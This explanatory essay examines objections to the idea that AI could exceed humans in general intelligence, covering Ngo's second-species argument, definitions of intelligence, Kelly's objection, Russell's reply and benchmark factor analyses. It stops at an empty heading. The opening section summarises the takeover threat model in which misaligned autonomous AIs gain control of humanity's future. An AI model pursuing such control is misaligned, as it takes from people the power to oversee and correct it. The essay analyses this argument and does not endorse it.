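# Objections to the idea that AI can exceed humans in general intelligence

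## What it would mean for AI to exceed humans

"Superintelligence" usually means a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, machines become much more intelligent than people, who then lose control of them. Critics, including some prominent AI researchers, reject the premise that machines could become this intelligent. Some hold that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, others that no system can be good at everything, and others that something outside the machine, such as the supply of data, limits what intelligence can do.

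### The second-species argument

A careful statement of the argument comes from Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.) Ngo starts from human history. People control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build machines that surpass them, and the machines do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo therefore calls this the second-species argument. The version he defends is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of the following:

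1. People will build AIs that are "much more intelligent than humans", which Ngo equates with superintelligent.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals: they will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The last three premises are all about the AIs introduced in the first, so refuting the first would defeat the argument as it stands. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks his confidence in the four premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. He grants that people can reasonably disagree about all four.

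Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He attributes this definition to the AI researcher Shane Legg, but says he rephrased it slightly for readers unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Legg's own wording refers to goals and environments, but his framework includes the goal in the environment, so an environment amounts to a task. The agent's body is also part of the environment, and the word "cognitive" keeps physical strength from counting as intelligence.

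Ngo's conclusion restates the first premise as AIs being much better than humans "at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". He means systems that can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training, as people run companies using skills that evolution and childhood shaped on quite different problems. A large collection of programs, each tuned to one task, would not be a central case, although Ngo sees a spectrum rather than a sharp line. He also sets a very high bar for "greatly exceeding" humans. The system must do better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. A machine could fall well short of that and still outthink any government, so an objection that rules out AI meeting Ngo's bar does not necessarily rule out AI that outthinks governments.

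### Definitions from Good, Bostrom, and Legg and Hutter

The idea is much older than Ngo's argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

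Good's definition is broad, but his inference depends on only a small part of it. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough for the step on which the intelligence explosion depends. Definitions in this debate often require more than the arguments that use them need.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His later book *Superintelligence*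 (Bostrom, 2014) gives the definition now in general use, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

"Virtually" allows the system a few weak spots, and somebody has to decide which domains are "of interest". Bostrom also uses a looser wording, which speaks of outperforming the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, a critic of Bostrom, remarked in a lecture that Bostrom concedes this phrase is vague. Wilks (2019) also explained that the wording has to include many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

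In a text for Edge, an online magazine of ideas, Bostrom used "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom, so he is not committed to treating it as a single quantity. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, lists three ways a system could be superior to humans: it might do what a human does but faster, consist of many smaller intellects working together, or carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice.

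*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a definition that does yield a single number. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that they shared the idea of an individual who interacts with surroundings it does not fully know, learns from them and succeeds at its goals. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

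To turn the sentence into mathematics they let an agent and an environment exchange signals in turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands for the goal. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's overall score is

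Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, described purely by its behaviour, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, described in the same way, as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
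- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. It never exceeds 1.
- E contains all environments that have this limit on total reward and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of description halves it, so that a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
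- Υ(π), the result, is what Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are the contestable part. E is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point to intelligence tests, where people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in measuring intelligence.

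Some consequences of the formula are intuitive. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, and no computer could run it.

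It is unclear how humans would score on this measure. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might score rather modestly next to some learning algorithms. Calculation can't settle the question, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. The formula therefore gives "more intelligent than humans" a precise meaning, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether a given machine fits it.

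### Three readings of "exceeds humans"

These definitions do not all describe the same thing. The claim that AI will exceed humans has at least three possible meanings, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

**A higher place on a single scale.** On the single-scale view, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Legg and Hutter say their measure allows comparisons "on a single scale". Bostrom suggests the same view when he compares progress in AI to a train that is likely to rush through "Humanville Station" to the superhuman stop a short distance down the track.

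But an agent can have a higher total than another and still fail completely at something. If only two environments existed, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.100. It would outrank an agent that earned 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other, which would score 0.094. If the two description lengths were swapped, the ranking would reverse, with the first agent scoring 0.025 and the second 0.141.

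This also applies beyond the toy example, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, or technically the reference machine. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but they had no elegant way to remove the problem.

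One system **dominates** another if it is at least as good in every domain compared and better in some. Judging this doesn't require a common scale across domains. If one agent earns at least as much reward as another in every environment and more in some, its weighted total is higher under any positive weights, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect which agent ranks higher.

Good's definition is of this type, and so is that of the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Superintelligent* grades performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A superintelligence has to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal performance is enough because some games, such as noughts and crosses, leave no room to do better than a competent human, who can always force a draw.

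Strict dominance doesn't require a scale of intelligence, but a single skill at which people stay ahead is enough to rule it out. A system that is superhuman at some skills and subhuman at others neither dominates humans nor is dominated by them. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but it still requires AI to be ahead at nearly every skill.

**Decisive advantage.** On this reading, AI exceeds humans if it is superior in the particular abilities that would settle a contest for power, regardless of its other abilities. Dogs, for example, can follow scents that no human can detect, but humans still decide where dogs live. Ngo's introduction includes both this version and the more general one. Ngo writes that AIs will eventually be more capable than humans "at the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", meaning control of the world. His conclusion mentions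 technology and coordination.

"Decisive advantage" here refers to abilities, while Bostrom's similar term "decisive strategic advantage" refers to a position strong enough for complete world domination. Whether those abilities would be enough to reach such a position also depends on circumstances. Ngo lists several: how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate.

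This reading fits the second-species argument best of the three, but it is also the easiest to make true by definition. If "the abilities that would settle a contest" are whichever abilities the winner turns out to have, then whoever is superior in them must win, and we learn nothing about AI. The reading has content only if someone names the abilities in advance.

The reader who questioned Ngo's definition raised a related worry about Legg's. If intelligence means success at achieving goals, then more of it is always an advantage by definition. The reader thought this should be an open question, and gave the example of an agent that wins trust because it can prove itself less clever than its rivals. Ngo liked the example and agreed that a definition in terms of cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful.

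An AI that dominates humans also ranks above them on any scale that rewards each ability. But an AI can rank higher on such a scale without dominating humans, as the two-environment example shows, and it can have a decisive advantage without doing either. Each objection therefore has to be tested against all three readings of "exceed."

### Three kinds of objection

Some critics deny that the comparison makes sense. The best-known objection, from an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is that intelligence has many dimensions. If the dimensions have no common measure, asking which of two minds is more intelligent is like asking which of two boxes is bigger when one is longer and the other wider. This objection applies most directly to the single-scale view. It is weaker against dominance, since a box that is longer, wider and taller is bigger by anyone's standard. How often one mind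 exceeds another on every dimension is partly an empirical question, and depends on whether abilities tend to rise together.

Other critics accept the comparison but argue that general superiority is impossible. Some appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Others argue, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does, that all intelligence is specialised. Much depends on what "general" means. Outperforming every rival on every conceivable problem is far harder than outperforming people at what people care about, and Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" requires only the latter.

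The remaining critics accept that a machine might surpass humans but argue that something outside the machine limits how far ahead it can get, or how useful its lead can be. The limit might come from training data that humans produced, from the environment in which any intelligence has to act, or from problems on which people already do nearly as well as the available information permits. These critics dispute the "much" in Ngo's first premise and the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition. Their objections can apply to all three readings, including decisive advantage, but the force of the objections depends on where the limit lies. A limit protects humanity only if it is below the level at which a contest for power would be settled, so showing that a limit exists is not enough. Even a low limit would not answer the risk arguments that don't depend on Ngo's first premise.

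## Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known version of this objection in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He was responding to people who kept asking him after his talks whether AIs would become so much smarter than humans that they would take all our jobs and resources and humanity would go extinct. Kelly argues that this scenario depends on five assumptions for which there is no evidence, and he counters each one with a "heresy" of his own.

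| Assumption that Kelly attacks | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially so | Intelligence has more than one dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless |
| AIs will have general-purpose minds, as humans do | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thought in other materials |
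| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress requires other things besides intelligence |

Only the first of Kelly's five counter-claims disputes that human and machine intelligence can be compared. A machine could outperform people without thinking as they do and without being unlimited. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, goes further, arguing that all five counter-claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist.

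### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a line, with small animals at the low end, human geniuses higher up, and AI eventually passing them. He compares this to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. The biologist David Hillis drew the tree of life as a disk instead, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans are all on the rim, and they are equally evolved in the sense that each comes from an unbroken chain of some three billion years of successful reproduction.

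Kelly thinks that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. If it had only one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. Zoologists use many measures for many kinds of cognition. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but many of its other abilities are "dim compared to ours". Kelly sees each mind as a bundle of abilities, including deduction, spatial reasoning and several types of memory, each with its own continuum. Calculators and search engines already outperform people on some of these continua. He writes that when a machine solves a problem we couldn't, we want to call it smarter, when really it is different.

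Kelly's comparison with evolution is too weak to support his objection, since cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved in his sense, but cheetahs are faster. His line-up of animals is better evidence. It makes it plausible that some pairs of minds have no definite ranking, but it doesn't follow that this is true of every pair. Kelly himself compares minds on single abilities, and those comparisons are enough to rank some minds overall.

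### A worked example

Suppose that intelligence consisted of three abilities, and that a human and two machines had the following scores.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Machine B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Intelligence has three dimensions here, but Machine B is better than the human on all of them, so we can rank the two without weighting the dimensions. If "smarter than humans" means anything, B is smarter than this human.

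Machine A is harder to rank against the human because it is far ahead in two domains and slightly behind in the third, so the ranking depends on how the domains are weighted. If the weights add up to 1 and the third domain has weight *w*, A's total is 9(1 − *w*) + 4*w*, or 9 − 5*w*. The human's total is 5 whatever the weights are, so the human outranks A only if the third domain carries more than 80% of the weight. Someone who thinks the three domains are about equally important will put A ahead by about 7.3 to 5.

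A's total exceeds B's score of 6 only if *w* is below 0.6, so two people could agree that both machines are smarter than the human and still disagree about which machine is smarter.

The 80% threshold depends on the units as well as the weights, which helps Kelly's case. If the test for the third domain gave marks out of 100 instead of 10, the human would score 50 on it and A would score 40. The human would then outrank A if the third domain had more than about 29% of the weight, even though neither's abilities had changed. It is hard to say what the right marking scheme would be for abilities as different as remembering acorns and proving theorems. B would still rank above the human after any such change, because it would still score higher on the third domain (60 to 50 in this case).

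So Kelly's premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If intelligence has many dimensions, then in some pairs of minds one is clearly smarter, in others neither is, and in many the answer is the same under most weightings of the dimensions but not all. That is a good reason to distrust charts that rank intelligence along a single line, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

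### The baseball reply and the question of which domains count

The Princeton post makes the same point with baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and with power. These are different skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them, and so vastly better at the position. The author takes no side on whether human intelligence is one thing or many, and thinks it is an open question whether machine intelligence must be a bundle of separate capabilities. If it is, machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they become smarter.

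A reader who commented on the post found the analogy not entirely satisfying. We know pretty well which skills make a good center fielder and can measure them, but the reader asked whether we know the components of intelligence as well. This is a better objection than Kelly's own, because whether B dominates the human depends on which domains are on the list. If we add a fourth domain in which B is worse than the human, B no longer dominates. A critic who is allowed to keep adding domains will probably find one in which B is worse.

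If every possible task is allowed, the critic can always find one on which the supposedly better agent does worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent dominates any other across all environments that a computer could simulate, the kind of set over which Legg and Hutter's intelligence score adds up rewards. If agent B seems to dominate agent A, the two must act differently at some point. Someone can then write an environment that reproduces the events up to that point and from there gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as A does, and nothing to any other. B does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate A.

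Weighted totals don't solve this problem, because they depend on the choice of reference machine, in effect a programming language. Leike and Hutter showed how much an unrestricted choice can change the scores. AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to be the most intelligent, scores almost zero with one reference machine, while an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can with another. They consider the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but they also report that an earlier attempt to define a natural one failed.

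These theorems don't help Kelly's objection, because they apply to humans as well as to AIs. If an AI had to do better than humans in every conceivable environment to count as smarter, then by the same standard no human would be smarter than a program that does nothing, since some conceivable environments reward only doing nothing. To say that people are smarter than that program, we have to exclude environments contrived to favor it, as Bostrom does with the phrase "domains of interest". Any list of such domains will reflect what the people who chose them care about, but once the list is fixed, whether a machine beats people in every domain on it is a question of fact.

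### Whether one machine could do everything better

Kelly's second argument is about facts, and it could be true even if "smarter than humans" makes perfect sense. He expects machines to exceed humans in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". In the example, he expects many machines like A but none like B.

One of his reasons is that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average human at every physical task a person does. The other is the engineering maxim that it's impossible to optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose device will lose to specialised ones.

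The trade-off is real when resources are fixed. If every mind had 15 points to divide among the three domains, a machine could get ahead of the human in one domain only by falling behind in another. But machine B has 18 points. A data centre can have more memory, energy and training than a brain, so a trade-off within each system doesn't prevent one system from beating another in every domain. Kelly is right that a specialist with 18 points could put them all into the first domain and beat B there, but B doesn't have to beat that specialist to exceed humans. The maxim would count against B if people were the specialists at the tasks on the list, as Yann LeCun has argued they are.

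The historical argument also depends on whether one compares people with a single machine or with machines as a class. If machines as a class already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, then a controller that could use the right machine for each job would beat them too. Kelly expects engineers to combine different kinds of artificial cognition into larger "societies of mind", which makes it less clear why the limits of a single device should matter.

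Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the probability of a superhuman AI is greater than zero. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some preparation but shouldn't guide policy in general. He also agrees with those who worry about superhuman AI that engineers should try to give AIs values that match ours. Nine years later, in *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026), he still described intelligence as having parts, and hoped that AI would be an instrument for taking it apart, as a cyclotron is for matter.

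### Russell's chimpanzees

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible*. The passage also appears in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article he adapted from the book. Russell grants much of Kelly's premise. He says people can't be put in strict order of intelligence, because one may have more spatial intelligence and another more social intelligence. He calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of the Go-playing program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine.

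Russell's first reply is that a machine could exceed humans in all the relevant dimensions, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. But Russell regards this as a rather strong assumption and doesn't think he needs it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. If an advantage in one dimension made the comparison meaningless, then "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too. Russell writes that this would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it.

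It doesn't matter much whether Russell is right about chimpanzees and digits, since Kelly's squirrel would work equally well as an example. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a favourable review of *Human Compatible*, praises the passage as an example of showing that an argument proves too much, meaning that if it worked, it would also refute something everyone believes.

An admirer of Kelly could accept that it isn't really meaningful to ask whether humans are smarter than chimpanzees. A sympathetic writer in The New Atlantis said the same about ranking the intelligence of dogs, crows and chimps, because each is equally well adapted to its own way of life. Extending that view to humans is at least consistent, but it makes Russell's other point more important. The fate of chimpanzees depended on particular things that humans could do and chimpanzees couldn't, whether or not we call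 humans "smarter". The second-species argument could therefore be restated in terms of those abilities, without using the word.

Russell's example therefore shifts the question from whether AI could exceed humans on every dimension to whether it could gain a decisive advantage over them. The example doesn't identify which abilities gave humans their advantage, so we can't use it to judge whether an AI with a given set of strengths would have enough of those abilities.

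*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a well-known parody, makes a similar case against demanding a single metric. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. One of their seven "proofs" is that "human-level largeness" is undefined, since it might refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. They argue that because people who speak of larger-than-human machines have no one metric in mind, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions".

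The joke works because everyone knows that an ocean liner is bigger than a person by any measure. But measures of size tend to increase together, partly for geometric reasons. If an object doubles in height and keeps its shape, its width also doubles and its volume grows eightfold. Whether abilities also tend to increase together is an empirical question that can't be settled by parody.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on weighting

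Versions of Kelly's premise are still common. In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane rejected the idea of such a scale. The commentator Mike Brock complained in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give the most careful recent defence of the premise.

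In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, except that the agent must achieve its goals by using information. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, but they deny that anyone could reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider how such a number might be constructed. One would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, give each type a weight, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results. The formula for combining them might need to penalize a system heavily for incompetence at something important, however brilliant it is elsewhere. (In the three-domain example, judging each mind by its worst score would put the human above machine A, with no weights at all.) If the result is 3.56 according to Model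 X, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

Using humans as the standard doesn't help, in their view. People function in a very limited range of environments and would die almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Any list of tasks that humans do well on is one that humans chose. Judging a language model by how it copes in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how we cope in the sea.

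Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single capacity lies behind performance on very different tasks. If one did, the choice of tasks would make little difference. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose theory of multiple intelligences, from his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*, treats linguistic, musical and spatial abilities, among others, as separate intelligences. Gardner holds that evolution prepared people for a number of specific intellectual operations rather than giving them one all-purpose mechanism for processing information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that picking out objects by sight in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and they see no reason to think that it belongs to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. This is the weakest part of their case, because Gardner's view is disputed and psychologists can measure how strongly abilities correlate.

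Chilson and Schwitzgebel's weighting argument is sound but limited. They say themselves that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost every plausible metric agrees, it hardly matters that none is uniquely correct. Similarly, no one weighting is correct for comparing machine A with the human, but A comes out ahead whenever the third domain has less than 80% of the weight. An AI could also be more intelligent than humans by almost any plausible metric. Their argument works well against a precise score and against the single-scale view as a general theory of minds, but it doesn't rule out such lopsided comparisons.

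### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) calls large language models "savant systems" because they combine extreme capabilities with significant deficits. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may make up its sources or agree with whatever the user already believes. Schneider counts chatbots as general intelligences because they can deal with many topics and several kinds of input. She does not count them as "strict AGI", by which she means a system whose cognitive behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a normal human.

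Schneider's main point is that AI might go from savant to superintelligence without ever being humanlike, whereas many people expect it to reach human level first. A system that is already far ahead of people in some respects would have to become worse at those things to match a normal human, and she sees no reason why its designers would do that just to satisfy a definition. People waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning could therefore miss the transition.

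Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such minds "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as we do. Strangeness is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but an octopus, like us, has to find food and mates. AI shares no such background with us, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence humans have met so far. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that, under definitions like Legg and Hutter's, an AI could be radically non-human but still comparable with people in reasoning, planning or scientific ability.

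So far, Chilson and Schwitzgebel have been arguing about how to describe minds, but they also predict that people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. They think savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at almost all intellectual tasks.

The prediction doesn't follow from the argument about weights. Machine B dominates the human even if no weighting is correct, so someone could accept their whole argument about weights and still expect an AI like B. The prediction therefore needs its own support. They write that AI systems are "highly unlikely to replicate every human capacity" because of limits in data and optimisation and because the underlying architecture is so different. Their examples of tasks that are hard for machines are interpreting everyday visual scenes reliably and handling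 objects with dexterity.

A different architecture is a reason to expect AI to have a different pattern of highs and lows, but not a reason to expect the lows to fall below the human level. A machine with scores of 60, 90 and 6 would be very strange but would still dominate the human in the example. Pocket calculators work nothing like brains, yet they multiply better than people do. Limits in data and optimisation are a better reason to expect AI to stay below the human level in some areas, but engineers may be able to overcome them. Schneider more cautiously suggests that AI may never outpace us in every respect, perhaps because it will remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. She also suggests that a future system combining language models with symbolic programs may achieve superintelligence.

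### Why odd failures prove little

Critics of AI often point to mistakes that no person would make. For example, researchers have made image-recognition programs mislabel images by changing them in ways people can't see. Some concluded that the programs had never understood the categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to keep making such mistakes but reject this conclusion. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. A program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

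Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the critics' mistake comes from the single-scale view, on which one egregious error would show that a system is nowhere near our level. That seems unfair to the single-scale view, because a weighted total can be high despite a complete failure in one area. Chilson and Schwitzgebel even allow that, on a linear scale, a system's strengths could make up for its deficits. Their advice is good whether or not intelligence has a scale, because a strange failure is evidence about the task on which it occurred and very little else.

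Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows a broadly humanlike set of abilities. In people, the puzzle-solving that IQ tests measure may go along with more general capacities, which is why an hour-long test could be evidence about the rest of a person's mind. A machine's high score is similar evidence only if abilities go together in machines too.

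## Whether AI abilities rise together

People's mental abilities tend to rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test usually did well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained the pattern. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests.

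Kevin Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than people depends partly on whether AI abilities rise together. If they do, a machine that has passed people in some domains is probably on its way to passing them in the rest. If engineers have to build each ability separately, we should expect machines that are far ahead of people in some domains and behind them in others.

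### How to find a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test.
2. Subtract the average score on each test from every score on it, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A result of 1 then means "one standard deviation above average" on every test, whether the test gave marks out of 10 or out of 100.
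3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no such relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one test-taker to another. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variation.) This sum is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, a high total means doing well across the board, which makes it a candidate for a general factor.
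5. Divide the variance of this sum by the total variance of all the columns, to get the share of the variation that the component accounts for.
6. Find a second weighted sum that varies as much as possible while having no correlation with the first, then a third, and so on.
7. Shuffle each column, so that the tests no longer have any real connection, and repeat the analysis many times. Keep only the components that are larger than shuffled data would normally produce. Statisticians call this last step parallel analysis.

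If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests, the share is 20% if the correlation r is 0, 60% if r is 0.5 and 92% if r is 0.9. With 39 tests, it is only 51% if r is 0.5. So the same percentage can reflect different correlations in analyses with different numbers of tests.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as the sum of a part that comes from one or more shared factors and a part specific to that test. It is used to explain only the shared part. Neither method determines how much each test *should* count, which was the problem with reducing intelligence to one number. The weights describe how scores vary among the test-takers in the table, and a different group could give different weights.

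In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes this statistical regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. The regularity is well established, but its cause is still in dispute. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Another theory holds that abilities help one another grow as a person develops. Under either explanation, abilities rise together without a single capacity causing it.

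### One factor in the scores of language models

Researchers repeat Spearman's exercise for AI by putting models in the rows of a table and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the columns. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they found a dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, but preferred the term general "achievement" to intelligence. The scores seemed to them to reflect crystallised intelligence, the psychologists' term for accumulated knowledge. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

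*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) more recently reported a similar result from the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and was strongly related to every benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI uses this regularity to rate models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, and that score predicts the model's results on the individual benchmarks well. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test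 almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for anything the single score misses. Its principal component analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. This share may be lower than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found partly because Epoch AI used more benchmarks. However, Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

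A second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) and negative weights to some tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The author couldn't tell what it was until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

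### Release dates and model size

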